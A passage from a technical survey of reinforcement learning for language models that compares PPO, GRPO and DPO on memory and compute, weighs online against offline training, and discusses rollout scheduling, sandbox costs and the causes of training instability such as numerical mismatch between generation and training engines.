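where ν measures the noise and c is the limit set by the value model's consistent errors. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise but can't raise the result above c. The table uses made-up values, with c = 0.8 and ν = 100 for PPO and c = 1 and ν = 1,000 for GRPO.

| Responses per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

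The training runs followed this pattern. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on maths, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points at batches of 4 and 16 responses, while GRPO led or tied at 1,024 and above. Wei and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to use a command line, with up to 64 turns per task. PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. Longer tasks seem to favour a value model because one reward at the end has to be shared among more actions. In tests on a simulated running robot, GRPO's noise ν rose from 144 to 4,032 as the task grew from 5 actions to 200.

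In the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours against 342). At 2,048 responses, GRPO needed 18% to 29% less computation than PPO to do as well. Dropping the value model therefore always saves memory, but on long tasks with a small budget it can increase the computation a run needs.

Wei and colleagues pretrained their value models for the job and gave them a reference solution or the task's hidden tests, which the policy never received. Other projects may not be able to do the same, and a laboratory that has no solutions to give the value model might see a smaller benefit. Each command-line setting also had only one training run.

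*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes POISE, which estimates value with fewer computing resources by training a small add-on to estimate a baseline from the policy's internal activity. With two responses per prompt, POISE beat PPO on the overall benchmark average for both a 4-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model, although PPO did better in some subjects.

### Removing the reward model and the reference

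If a program can check the answers, no reward model is needed. In the example, this saves another 16 GB and the computation of running the reward model on every response. The saving disappears if a judge model with a rubric replaces the reward model, because the judge also needs memory and computation and may be larger than the policy.

The reference model is used only to compute the KL penalty, so a run without the penalty doesn't need it. In the example, that leaves only the policy, which takes 128 GB. Lambert reports that many projects switched the penalty off when they moved from learned rewards to automatic checks. Khatri and colleagues also started from a version of GRPO without the penalty, and cite large training runs that did the same.

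The KL penalty is more useful with a learned reward than with a check for correct answers, because a learned reward becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference policy, while a correct mathematical answer stays correct. Ahmadian and colleagues describe the penalty as crucial with a learned reward, since responses become less coherent without it. But checks have flaws too, and dropping the penalty removes one obstacle to exploiting them.

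### How DPO avoids generating responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor generation during training. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the solution of the RLHF objective given earlier, which for a reward r is

best policy = reference × e^(r/β) / Z

where each policy stands for the probability it gives a response, and Z is the rescaling factor for the prompt. Computing Z would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which nobody can do. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

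r = β log(best policy / reference) + β log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between two rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only that difference, which gives

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(β log(policy(a) / reference(a)) − β log(policy(b) / reference(b)))

This is the formula for training a reward model, with the policy in the reward model's place, and the loss is the same.

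At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so the formula predicts 50% for every pair and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of a and halving that of b raises the prediction only to 53.5%. To match labellers who choose a 73% of the time, the ratio of a's probability to b's must shift 22,000-fold, the same as in RLHF at this β.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. Training can therefore lower it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected response falls further. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody has compared. Some projects add a term that keeps the preferred response likely. Lanchantin and colleagues tried this when training on fresh responses and saw no benefit, but in their runs the preferred responses had not become much less likely even without the term.

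With PPO or GRPO, any bad behaviour the policy develops during training shows up in the rollouts, where the reward model can give it a low score. DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't sample responses from the current policy, so the behaviour can go unnoticed until someone tests the model.

The table compares the memory each algorithm needs when every model has 8 billion parameters.

| Algorithm | In training | Frozen | Memory |
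|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value model | reward model, reference | 288 GB |
| GRPO or RLOO | policy | reward model, reference | 160 GB |
| GRPO with an automatic check | policy | reference | 144 GB |
| GRPO with an automatic check and no KL penalty | policy | none | 128 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference | 144 GB |

A team can also reduce DPO's memory use to 128 GB. DPO's dataset and reference model never change, so the team can compute the reference model's probabilities once and then unload that model. DPO also needs less memory for activations than GRPO, because it processes only two responses per prompt in each update, while GRPO processes the whole group.

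Real runs use far more memory than this. Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 H200 GPUs, which have about 4,500 GB of memory in total, and used at least 8 more GPUs to generate responses. The differences in the table matter most to a team with only a few GPUs.

### Online and offline training compared

DPO can also train on fresh responses from the current policy. In this version, called online DPO, a reward model or an automatic check ranks the responses, and the loss stays the same. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of fresh responses by changing only where the responses come from.

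Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind compared offline and online training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using a close relative of DPO. The offline version trained on a fixed set of human comparisons. The online version trained on the policy's new responses, labelled by a preference model fitted to the same comparisons, so it used no additional human information. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, online training generally did better on all four datasets, and its best results were higher. The gap was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two datasets. The researchers tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, which should have favoured the offline version.

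They then looked for the cause of the gap and found that neither a wider range of responses nor better ones explained it. Larger policies didn't close it either. The offline policies were better at telling which of two responses people preferred but worse at writing good ones. Offline training improved most reliably when the dataset's responses resembled those of the starting policy, which makes it more like the first stage of online training. A preference model judged the responses in these experiments. The policies were compared at equal KL divergence, not equal computation, so online training's advantage may be smaller when computation is taken into account.

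Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta made a similar comparison in 2025 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested offline, semi-online and online versions. In the semi-online version, the model that writes the responses receives the policy's latest parameters only every few updates. An automatic check graded the maths answers, and an open reward model scored the chat responses. The chat column shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge.

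| Training | Maths (Math500) | Chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 |

Offline DPO achieved more than half of online DPO's improvement in maths but only about a quarter of it in chat. The differences among the last three rows are small, and in maths they are within the margin of error. So the choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than whether the responses were recent. The chat results may somewhat overstate the benefit of online training, because the reward model gave long answers higher scores and the online policies learned to write them. The benchmark's length adjustment should remove most of that effect, but perhaps not all.

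This result comes from a single starting model, but it agrees with Tang and colleagues' experiments. Online DPO also beat offline DPO on all five measures for an image generator in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026).

Offline DPO is still in use because it is simple and takes little compute. Banerjee and colleagues used it for the dozens of models in their 2026 budget comparison. It is also appealing when each rollout is long. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent that researches questions online. The fine-tuned model made several attempts at each task, a language model scored them, and the two best and two worst attempts formed four pairs. A single round of generation produced about 21,000 pairs, and training required no further searches.

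The semi-online results suggest a compromise for such cases. In maths, refreshing the responses only every 100 updates gave 58.9, as good as refreshing them after every update. In chat, the same interval made training too unstable, but refreshing every 5 or 10 updates worked. Between refreshes, many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for the next update.

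## Generating responses, the largest part of training time

PPO, GRPO and online DPO need new responses from the policy throughout training. Generating them usually takes longer than scoring them and updating the policy combined. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed each stage of training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens.

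| Task | Generation | Reward | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Code | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| Tasks graded by a judge | 71% | 7% | 22% |

In *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that generating responses took 64% to 82% of the time in each training iteration. The share rose with the maximum response length. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems, using eight A40 GPUs and 128 responses per batch.

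### Why generation is slow

A language model generates one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. When updating the model on a finished response, a GPU can process all the tokens together. To generate each new token, the GPU has to read the model's parameters from its memory. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, so a GPU that reads 2 terabytes a second needs at least 8 milliseconds per token. A response of 16,000 tokens takes more than two minutes, however fast the GPU can calculate.

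Many responses can share each fetch of the model's weights. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, adding one token to a single response took 15.4 milliseconds, and adding one to each of 128 responses took 24.4 milliseconds. The GPUs generated 128 times as many tokens in 1.6 times the time, so generation is efficient only while many responses are in progress.

Synchronous training can't update the policy until every response in the batch is finished. If 127 responses have 1,000 tokens each and one has 16,000, the batch takes 16,000 steps. In that time the GPUs could generate 128 × 16,000 = 2,048,000 tokens, but the responses contain only 143,000, or 7% of that. For the last 15,000 steps, the GPUs work on a single response.

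Real batches are often nearly this uneven. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, only one response was still being generated for 46% to 82% of the generation time. With a 16,000-token limit, GPUs averaged 13.71 trillion operations a second early in a batch and 0.11 trillion near the end. Cutting off long responses would save time, but Hu, Liu and colleagues argue in *DORA* (2026) that these are often the most valuable, because they contain the longest chains of reasoning.

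### Scheduling long responses together

Gao and colleagues put most of the long responses into separate rounds. In a short round that needs eight responses to each of 128 prompts, their system starts 160 prompts with ten responses each. It keeps the first eight responses to each of the first 128 prompts to finish, stops everything else, and puts the other 32 prompts in a queue. After four such rounds, the queue holds 128 prompts, and the system runs a long round in which every response can finish. In a test on code, this made the longest response in the short rounds up to 8.9 times shorter.

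The system wastes the computation spent on responses it stops. When a prompt finishes in a short round, its two slowest responses are never used for training, so Gao and colleagues aren't quite right that the method changes only the order of the training data. Hu and colleagues object that discarding long responses distorts the comparison within each group, on which GRPO relies. The effect was probably small in Gao and colleagues' runs, where validation scores were nearly identical to those from ordinary synchronous training.

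Their system also gives idle GPUs other work. It scores each response as soon as it is complete, and can start calculating the next update while the last responses are still being generated. It changes the parameters only after all the responses are finished, so the same version of the policy generates the whole batch. For a 7-billion-parameter model, better scheduling of the scoring helped more than separating the long responses.

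### Moving idle processors to the last responses

Zhao and colleagues instead give the last responses more GPUs. Their method, PAT, uses tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of the model across several GPUs so that each GPU fetches fewer parameters per token. With one response left, using eight GPUs instead of two cut the time per token from 15.4 to 9.6 milliseconds. With 128 responses left, the same change raised it from 24.4 to 30.9 milliseconds because the GPUs spent more time exchanging results. PAT therefore starts with small groups of GPUs and switches to larger ones when it predicts that this will save more time than the switch takes, which was 5.5 seconds in one test.

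This doesn't change which responses the policy is likely to write, so it shouldn't affect the trained model's quality. But its benefit is limited, since using four times as many GPUs made the last response only 1.6 times as fast. Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *BatchGen*, also move unfinished responses to idle GPUs and split them up. They completed batches up to 2.3 times as fast on 128 GPUs, though some of the gain came from more efficient use of models that send each token to only a few sub-networks.

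### Stopping and resuming responses

A system can also stop long responses and continue them later, a method known as partial rollouts. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *APRIL*, start 512 responses when they need 256, and stop generation once 256 have finished. They save the unfinished responses and continue them first in the next round.

The policy changes between rounds, however, so one version may generate the start of a response and another the end. About 40% of the tokens in a typical later batch came from earlier versions. No response needed more than five versions to complete.

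Resuming an unfinished response after a parameter update can also take extra computation. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. The updated parameters would produce different results, so many systems reprocess the unfinished text, which takes longer the more the model has written.

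Zhou and colleagues report that partial rollouts raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of maths competition problems, by an average of 2.1 points across 12 comparisons. Most of this came from two comparisons, with gains of 8.2 and 12.8 points. The other ten ranged from a loss of 1.6 to a gain of 2.6 and averaged a gain of 0.4. In several of the runs without partial rollouts, responses suddenly grew to the maximum length late in training and scores fell, which may explain the two large gains. The results are stronger evidence that partial rollouts did little harm than that they improve a model.

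### Generating while the parameters change

In asynchronous training, some GPUs write responses continuously while others update the policy, without waiting for a whole batch to finish. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) used 48 H100 GPUs for generation and 80 for training. Whenever a response finishes, another starts, so the number in progress stays constant. After each update, generation pauses briefly to load the new parameters, then resumes the unfinished responses. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on an open model trained this way, describes these methods as critical for long responses.

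Piché and colleagues compared PipelineRL with the conventional approach, which generates responses for several updates and then carries out those updates before generating more. Doing more updates per round keeps the GPUs busier, but the later updates use older responses. Training became unstable with 64 updates per round. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as the conventional approach with 32 updates per round, the most that remained stable. This speedup is approximate because the researchers partly estimated how fast the conventional approach would run on 128 GPUs.

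Responses written by an earlier version of the policy are called stale. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up while the model writes a response from that which builds up while the finished response waits for training. If a response starts under version 10, finishes under version 13 and enters training under version 15, it is five versions old, three from writing and two from waiting. Long responses take longer to write, so they tend to be the stalest.

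To correct for staleness, the training code can weight each token by the ratio that PPO clips, so a token that has become 1.5 times as likely since it was written counts 1.5 times as much. The same weights can help with small numerical differences between the generation and training software. Very large weights make updates noisy, so *Motif 3* (2026) keeps them between 0.2 and 5 and uses only responses at most one step old.

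Some of the tokens in PipelineRL's training data came from a version of the policy about 50 updates old. By a standard measure, the data still represented the current policy about as well as data from the conventional method with eight updates per round. Only the early tokens of a long response were that old, and the later ones came from recent versions. Piché and colleagues also kept the old KV cache after each update instead of reprocessing the text, which moved the responses only slightly further from what the current policy would write.

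A strict limit on staleness brings back some of the waiting. Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReFlow* that if data can be at most one version old, GPUs have little else to do while the longest responses finish, but much older data can make training unstable. In their tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, GPUs could be idle for up to 60% of an iteration, depending on how many were assigned to each job. ReFlow uses the idle time to train again on selected recent responses. Selection matters because simply reusing a fixed share of the previous step's responses slowed learning and produced a worse model.

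Hu and colleagues at Meituan keep several versions of the policy running at once. When a new version arrives, some GPUs keep running the old one until it finishes its responses. Each response therefore comes from a single version, and the system can move the response's KV cache between GPUs without recomputing it. On 4,096 processors, a 560-billion-parameter model generated responses 3.6 times as fast as with Meituan's synchronous system on reasoning tasks, and up to 6.2 times as fast on agent tasks.

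In a smaller test with a 32-billion-parameter model, this method's reward stayed close to that of synchronous training over 100 steps, while partial rollouts ended with a lower reward. This is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' results, but Hu and colleagues used a larger model and their own version of partial rollouts, and they compared training rewards instead of test scores. The harm from mixing policy versions may depend on the model and settings, so a laboratory would benefit from running its own short comparison with synchronous training.

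The table compares the reported speed-ups. VeRL is a widely used open-source training system.

| Method | Baseline | Speed-up | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long responses together, plus other scheduling (Gao and colleagues) | synchronous veRL | 2.03 to 2.56 | nearly identical validation scores |
| More GPUs for the last responses (Zhao and colleagues) | veRL with tuned settings | 1.05 to 1.37 | none expected |
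| Partial rollouts (Zhou and colleagues) | synchronous generation | 1.08 to 1.49, generation only | from −1.6 to +12.8 points |
| Updates during generation (Piché and colleagues) | 32 updates per round, partly estimated | about 2 | similar scores to comparable models |
| Several policy versions (Hu and colleagues) | synchronous training | up to 2.12 | similar reward |
| Reusing recent responses (Tian and colleagues) | synchronous and asynchronous systems | up to 2.06 | comparable or better |

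These figures can't be used to rank the methods because their baselines differ too much. Hu and colleagues' system, for instance, was 2.12 times as fast as synchronous training but only 1.11 times as fast as partial rollouts on the same 128 GPUs. Faster generation also speeds up the whole iteration by a smaller factor, because the other stages still take time. If generation takes 70% of an iteration and becomes 1.49 times as fast, the whole iteration becomes only 1.3 times as fast. Even instant generation would make it only 3.3 times as fast, unless the stages overlap.

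### Asynchronous training at DeepSeek

DeepSeek now uses asynchronous generation for nearly all its reinforcement learning, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Generation and training take turns on the same GPUs, so nobody has to decide how to divide the GPUs between them. Each task has a limit on the number of responses in progress, and the system is designed to stay at that limit.

DeepSeek tried three ways of doing so. It first started several extra batches and added a whole batch after each training step, which made the training metrics swing wildly. Next, it started a new prompt whenever all the responses to an earlier one had finished. This second method often stalled because one long response could hold up its whole group.

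The method it kept counts finished responses across all prompts. If GRPO needs eight responses per prompt, the system starts a new prompt as soon as any eight responses have finished, even if each belongs to a different prompt. A slow response therefore occupies only its own slot.

The system can stop generation after any token, and it does so to train once enough responses are ready. It saves the KV cache of each unfinished response and reuses it with the updated policy, as PipelineRL does. This avoids the reprocessing that Hu and colleagues cite as a drawback of partial rollouts.

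Asynchronous training also favours short responses at first. The early responses all start at about the same time, so the short ones finish first and dominate the first training batches. The model could learn to write too little before the long responses arrive. Later, long responses that started earlier finish alongside new short ones, and the batches contain a more even mix of lengths. DeepSeek discards some of the early short responses and can limit how many responses from each dataset are in progress.

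To control staleness, DeepSeek limits the share of off-policy data in training and masks tokens that are too old. Masked tokens stay in the response as context but don't affect the update, so the recent part of a long response can still be used when the whole response would be too stale. DeepSeek has shown that the method works at scale, but it hasn't published a speed-up or a comparison with synchronous training, so it's unclear how much time the method saves.

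### The cost of tools and sandboxes

In agent tasks, generation also pauses while commands and tests run and websites respond. *VenusRL* (2026) notes that a paused attempt can still occupy a generation slot, which leaves the GPU underused. Attempts also vary widely in duration. In *Heddle* (2026), the slowest took more than four times as long as the median.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) found that asynchronous training of coding agents cut the time per training step from 1.9 hours to 1.0, after correcting for a difference in computing rates. Even then, the training GPUs spent 41% of the time waiting for new attempts with one agent program and 66% with another. Setting up sandboxes and verifying the results took 2.3% and 3.9% of the time on average, though some cases took much longer.

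Sandboxes also account for little of the cost. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service Amazon uses to create them. In two weeks, 122 coding runs used 3.13 million sandboxes, an average of about 26,000 each. For three of the four groups of runs, sandboxes cost an estimated 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs at list prices. In a sample of attempts, each sandbox spent 74% to 91% of its life waiting for the model to write. A waiting sandbox keeps its memory reserved, and *VenusRL* identifies memory as the main limit on how many sandboxes a machine can hold.

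A shortage of sandboxes can still hold up the GPUs. When Yan and colleagues limited grading sandboxes to 32, waiting for one took 13.3% of the training step. Running the tests took 8% to 11% of the step with one test suite and 38% with two. When sandboxes cost 3% as much as the GPUs, doubling the spending on them would pay for itself if it shortened the run by about 3%.

But extra capacity doesn't always shorten a run. Yan and colleagues kept grading sandboxes ready in advance, which cut the typical wait for one from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. This reserved 2.46 times as much processor time for sandboxes, but after the first step, training was not clearly faster. Other attempts were usually in progress during the six-second waits anyway.

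The choice of sandbox affects both speed and the accuracy of the reward. According to *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most of the time in lightweight containers goes to setup and the agent's actions, while sandboxes with stronger isolation take longer to start. Isolation can also change the reward. When Yan and colleagues ran 500 known-correct solutions under different conditions, 15 received different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outside network access. Before training, they now check that each task's known solution passes under the exact conditions of the run and that an empty answer fails. This takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task.

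## Why large training runs become unstable

Faster generation saves money only if the training run finishes. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on an open 456-billion-parameter model, puts the rental cost of the model's reinforcement learning at $534,700 for three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs. A collapse after two weeks would have wasted about $356,000. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, report that when they trained Alibaba's Qwen models, collapse was often irreversible, even after they returned to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and changed the settings or the prompts.

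### What a failing run looks like

The clearest sign of instability is a falling reward. In one experiment in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the reward of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to almost zero about 1,000 steps later.

A policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, can also fall too far. The policy then writes nearly the same response every time, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. *DAPO* (2025) describes this in early runs with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

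Responses sometimes become excessively long. During MiniMax-M1's training, difficult prompts led to extremely long, repetitive answers, and later the ends of long responses became garbled.

The gradient norm, the overall size of the change computed for an update, can also spike. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the norm jumped from about 0.3 to 1.75 after some 500 steps. Entropy rose sharply at the same time, and accuracy fell.

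These signs don't always appear together. In the experiment with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward in another version of the run fell to about 0.4 without a large spike in the loss.

### How the loss function can cause trouble

Clipping in PPO and GRPO restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. The usual upper limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is 1.2, so a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the policy generates new responses, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. *Part I* (2025), a study of common training tricks, describes the resulting loop, in which rare tokens stay rare, the policy explores less, and training reinforces the common tokens further.

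*DAPO* raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 but keeps the lower one unchanged, because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens down to zero. The rare token's probability can then reach 0.0128, which is still a small step, but the higher limit kept entropy higher over many updates. This change raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths problems from 36% to 38%. A larger gain, from 42% to 50%, came from generating extra responses and discarding prompts on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. *DAPO* added its techniques one at a time, so the gains might have been different in another order.

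The MiniMax team found a wider limit less effective. The tokens it lost to clipping included words such as "However" and "Wait", which are rare but often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning. Its alternative, CISPO, limits the weight on a token without removing the token from the update. Each token contributes

min(ratio, cap) × advantage × log(probability)

and the code treats the first factor as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Suppose a token in a good response goes from 0.01 to 0.02 after the first update, so its ratio is 2. With clipping at 1.28, it has no further effect on the policy until the next batch. In CISPO with a cap of, say, 1.5, it keeps contributing with a weight of 1.5. The cap makes the gradient slightly biased, but every token still counts.

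On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy in half the steps. Khatri and colleagues also chose CISPO for their large-scale recipe. The MiniMax team made 16 updates per batch, which gave each token's ratio many chances to reach the limit. With one update per batch, the ratio would hardly move from 1, and the choice between these losses would matter much less.

The way the loss averages over tokens affects response length. GRPO first averages within each response, so a token in a 10,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response. According to *DAPO*, this barely penalised long stretches of gibberish, and responses grew unhealthily long. Averaging over all tokens in the batch fixed this. *MiniMax-M1* also averaged over all tokens, but its failed responses lengthened faster than its successful ones, so large negative updates piled up at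 the ends of long responses and the text there became garbled. The team combined the two kinds of averaging and tightened its limits on updates. It also stopped any response once 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was repeating itself.

### Why identical parameters give different probabilities

Large runs use separate engines for generation and training. Both engines load the same parameters and should compute the same probability for a given token, but they do the arithmetic and rounding differently.

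Most training uses a 16-bit number format called BF16, which has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.003 to 1, the result rounds back to 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 1, the total of 1.006 rounds up to about 1.0078. The engines add numbers in different orders because they divide the work differently among processors, and even a change in batch size can change the order.

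The differences multiply over a response. If the training engine gives each token in a 5,000-token response a probability 0.1% higher than the generation engine does, it gives the whole response a probability about 148 times as high (1.001^5000). Real errors go in both directions and mostly cancel. If each token's probability were equally likely to be 0.1% too high or too low, the probability of the whole response would typically be off by at most about 7%. With errors of 1%, it would typically be off by a factor of up to two.

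The training engine therefore computes updates for a policy slightly different from the one that generated the responses. Data that should be on-policy are off-policy, even without the staleness that asynchronous generation adds. In a short test, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* found that 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none when the two engines matched exactly.

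### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to only a few sub-networks, called experts. In each layer, a router picks the experts with the highest scores. If two experts have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can send the token to a different expert, which does a quite different calculation. The change then affects every later layer.

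*Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two engines on a small mixture-of-experts model with 24 layers. For the same token, the engines chose different experts in an average of 3.69 layers, and they agreed in every layer for only 8% of tokens. The table shows how often the engines' probabilities for a possible next token differed by a factor of more than 1.65. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

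| Model and position | Share of probabilities that differed this much |
|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.003% |
| Mixture of experts, same experts in every layer | 4.5% |
| Mixture of experts, different experts in at least one layer | 10.4% |
| Mixture of experts, different experts in seven or more layers | 18.5% |

Even when the engines routed the current token to the same experts, they had nearly always routed some earlier token to different ones, which may explain part of the gap between the first two rows.

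Training also changes the router. Zheng and colleagues found that after a single update to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response were different. This would happen even if both engines did identical arithmetic.

### Correcting the mismatch with weights

As with staleness, the usual correction is to weight each token in the update, here with a truncated importance weight:

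weight = min(training engine's probability / generation engine's probability, C)

If the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the generation engine gave it 0.02, the ratio is 5. With the limit C set to 2, the token's weight is 2. The limit reduces noise but introduces some bias. Masking is stricter and gives tokens whose ratio exceeds the limit a weight of zero. Either method can also use a single ratio for the whole response.

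Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tested these corrections on 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved 20% to 80% of the time. A sound method should get close to 100% on them. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a different training system.

| Method | Number format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
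|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no correction | BF16 | 73% and 84% | collapsed |
| GRPO, truncated token weights | BF16 | 82% and 88% | collapsed |
| GRPO, masking whole responses | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Simple policy gradient with importance weights | FP16 | 99% | stable |

FP16 also uses 16 bits but devotes more of them to precision. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.001, so both orders of addition in the earlier example give 1.0059. For whole responses, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller than in BF16, and the choice of algorithm no longer mattered much. However, FP16 can only represent numbers up to about 65,500, while BF16 goes up to about 3 × 10^38. Standard software rescales the gradients to fit FP16's range, but Qi and colleagues expect that extremely large models could be harder to handle.

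Weights can work better in BF16 than this test suggests. The 2026 zero-mismatch experiments combined truncated token weights with a rule that rejected responses on which the engines differed too much overall. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way closely tracked one trained with no mismatch. But the right thresholds are hard to find without a mismatch-free run for comparison, and the computation used to generate rejected responses is wasted.

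A fixed limit also affects some tokens more than others. If the training engine gives a token twice the odds that the generation engine does, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1 but only 1.05 for one at 0.95. Yu and colleagues therefore use a limit of roughly 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p), where p is the training engine's probability, which allows weights of up to 3.07 for the first token and 1.12 for the second. On the small mixture-of-experts model, training with this limit gave an average accuracy of 34.8% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 31.4% for a fixed limit of 2 and 31.0% for no correction. A masking method that drops tokens with ratios outside 0.5 to 5 reached 34.2%. Raising very small weights as well as limiting large ones reduced accuracy to 6.0%, from 28.9% before training.

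### Ratios for whole responses

Zheng and colleagues trace GRPO's instability to its token-by-token ratios. Importance weights are supposed to be averaged over many samples, but each position in a response has only one sampled token, so its ratio mostly adds noise. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response and takes its geometric mean per token:

GSPO ratio = (current probability of the response / old probability)^(1 / number of tokens)

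If every token's ratio is 1.001, GSPO's ratio for a 5,000-token response is 1.001 instead of 148. GSPO therefore uses narrow clipping limits, 0.9997 and 1.0004, so a successful response with that ratio would be clipped. GSPO clips about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, but the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned faster with GSPO from the same amount of computation.

But the explanation for this success may be wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment on a mixture-of-experts model of the same size, with and without GSPO's importance weights. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so the benefit probably comes from clipping whole responses. In Yu and colleagues' tests, GSPO had the second-best average on the 30-billion-parameter model but did worse than no correction on the small one.

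### Replaying the choice of experts

Another remedy for mixture-of-experts models is to record which experts the generation engine chose and make the training engine use the same ones. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced this method, called Rollout Routing Replay (R3), and reports that it made training more stable. Zheng and colleagues had already used a related method that replays the old policy's expert choices after an update. They needed it to train their model properly with GRPO but not with GSPO, and they warn that holding the choices fixed can limit what the model learns.

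Replay removes only part of the mismatch. In *Relax* (2026), which describes a training system, R3 reduced the difference between the engines' log-probabilities by about 38%, but the reward followed the same path with and without replay.

### Three accounts of the main cause

Qi and colleagues blame BF16's coarse rounding, while the zero-mismatch study, from May 2026, points to differences in how the generation and training engines calculate. The study's generation engine, VeXact, uses the same model code as the training engine and a fixed order of addition, so the two engines' probabilities match to the last bit. When a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model was trained with an ordinary generation engine, its training reward began to decline after step 280 and fell from 0.57 to 0.26. With VeXact, the reward kept improving and reached 0.75. The mismatch was the only difference between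 the runs, which is strong evidence that it can cause a collapse by itself.

These two accounts are compatible. Rounding seems to do little harm if both engines round in the same way, and higher precision makes their results nearly the same even when they calculate differently. A laboratory can therefore either match the engines' rounding or raise the precision.

The September 2026 study by Yu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the other findings. In their mixture-of-experts model, rounding explained the many small differences, but mismatched expert choices greatly increased the number of large ones. They call this mismatch a major amplifier but not the only source, whereas the paper that introduced R3 calls it the primary source of instability. FP16 alone gave 31.0% on the small model, the same as no correction, and barely helped on two larger ones, but Qi and colleagues had found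 clear gains from FP16 on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

The experiments differed in ways that may explain this. Qi and colleagues combined FP16 with importance weights on that model, while Yu and colleagues tested it without them. Yu and colleagues' runs were also short, at 87 steps with responses of up to about 1,000 tokens, and the uncorrected runs didn't collapse, so FP16 had no collapse to prevent. Their responses could also come from a model up to two versions old, and importance weights can correct for some of that staleness, while FP16 can't. The case for FP16 is good for dense models. For mixtures of experts, it probably needs to be combined with weights or replay, and nobody has yet separated the effects by forcing both engines to use the same experts throughout.

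The gap between the engines is worth monitoring, whatever its cause. Qi and colleagues saw it grow before every collapse, until some tokens had a probability near 1 in one engine and near 0 in the other. The KL divergence between the current and previous policies is a more common measure, but it doesn't always reveal the problem. In one failing run from the zero-mismatch study, it stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was falling.

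### What the remedies cost

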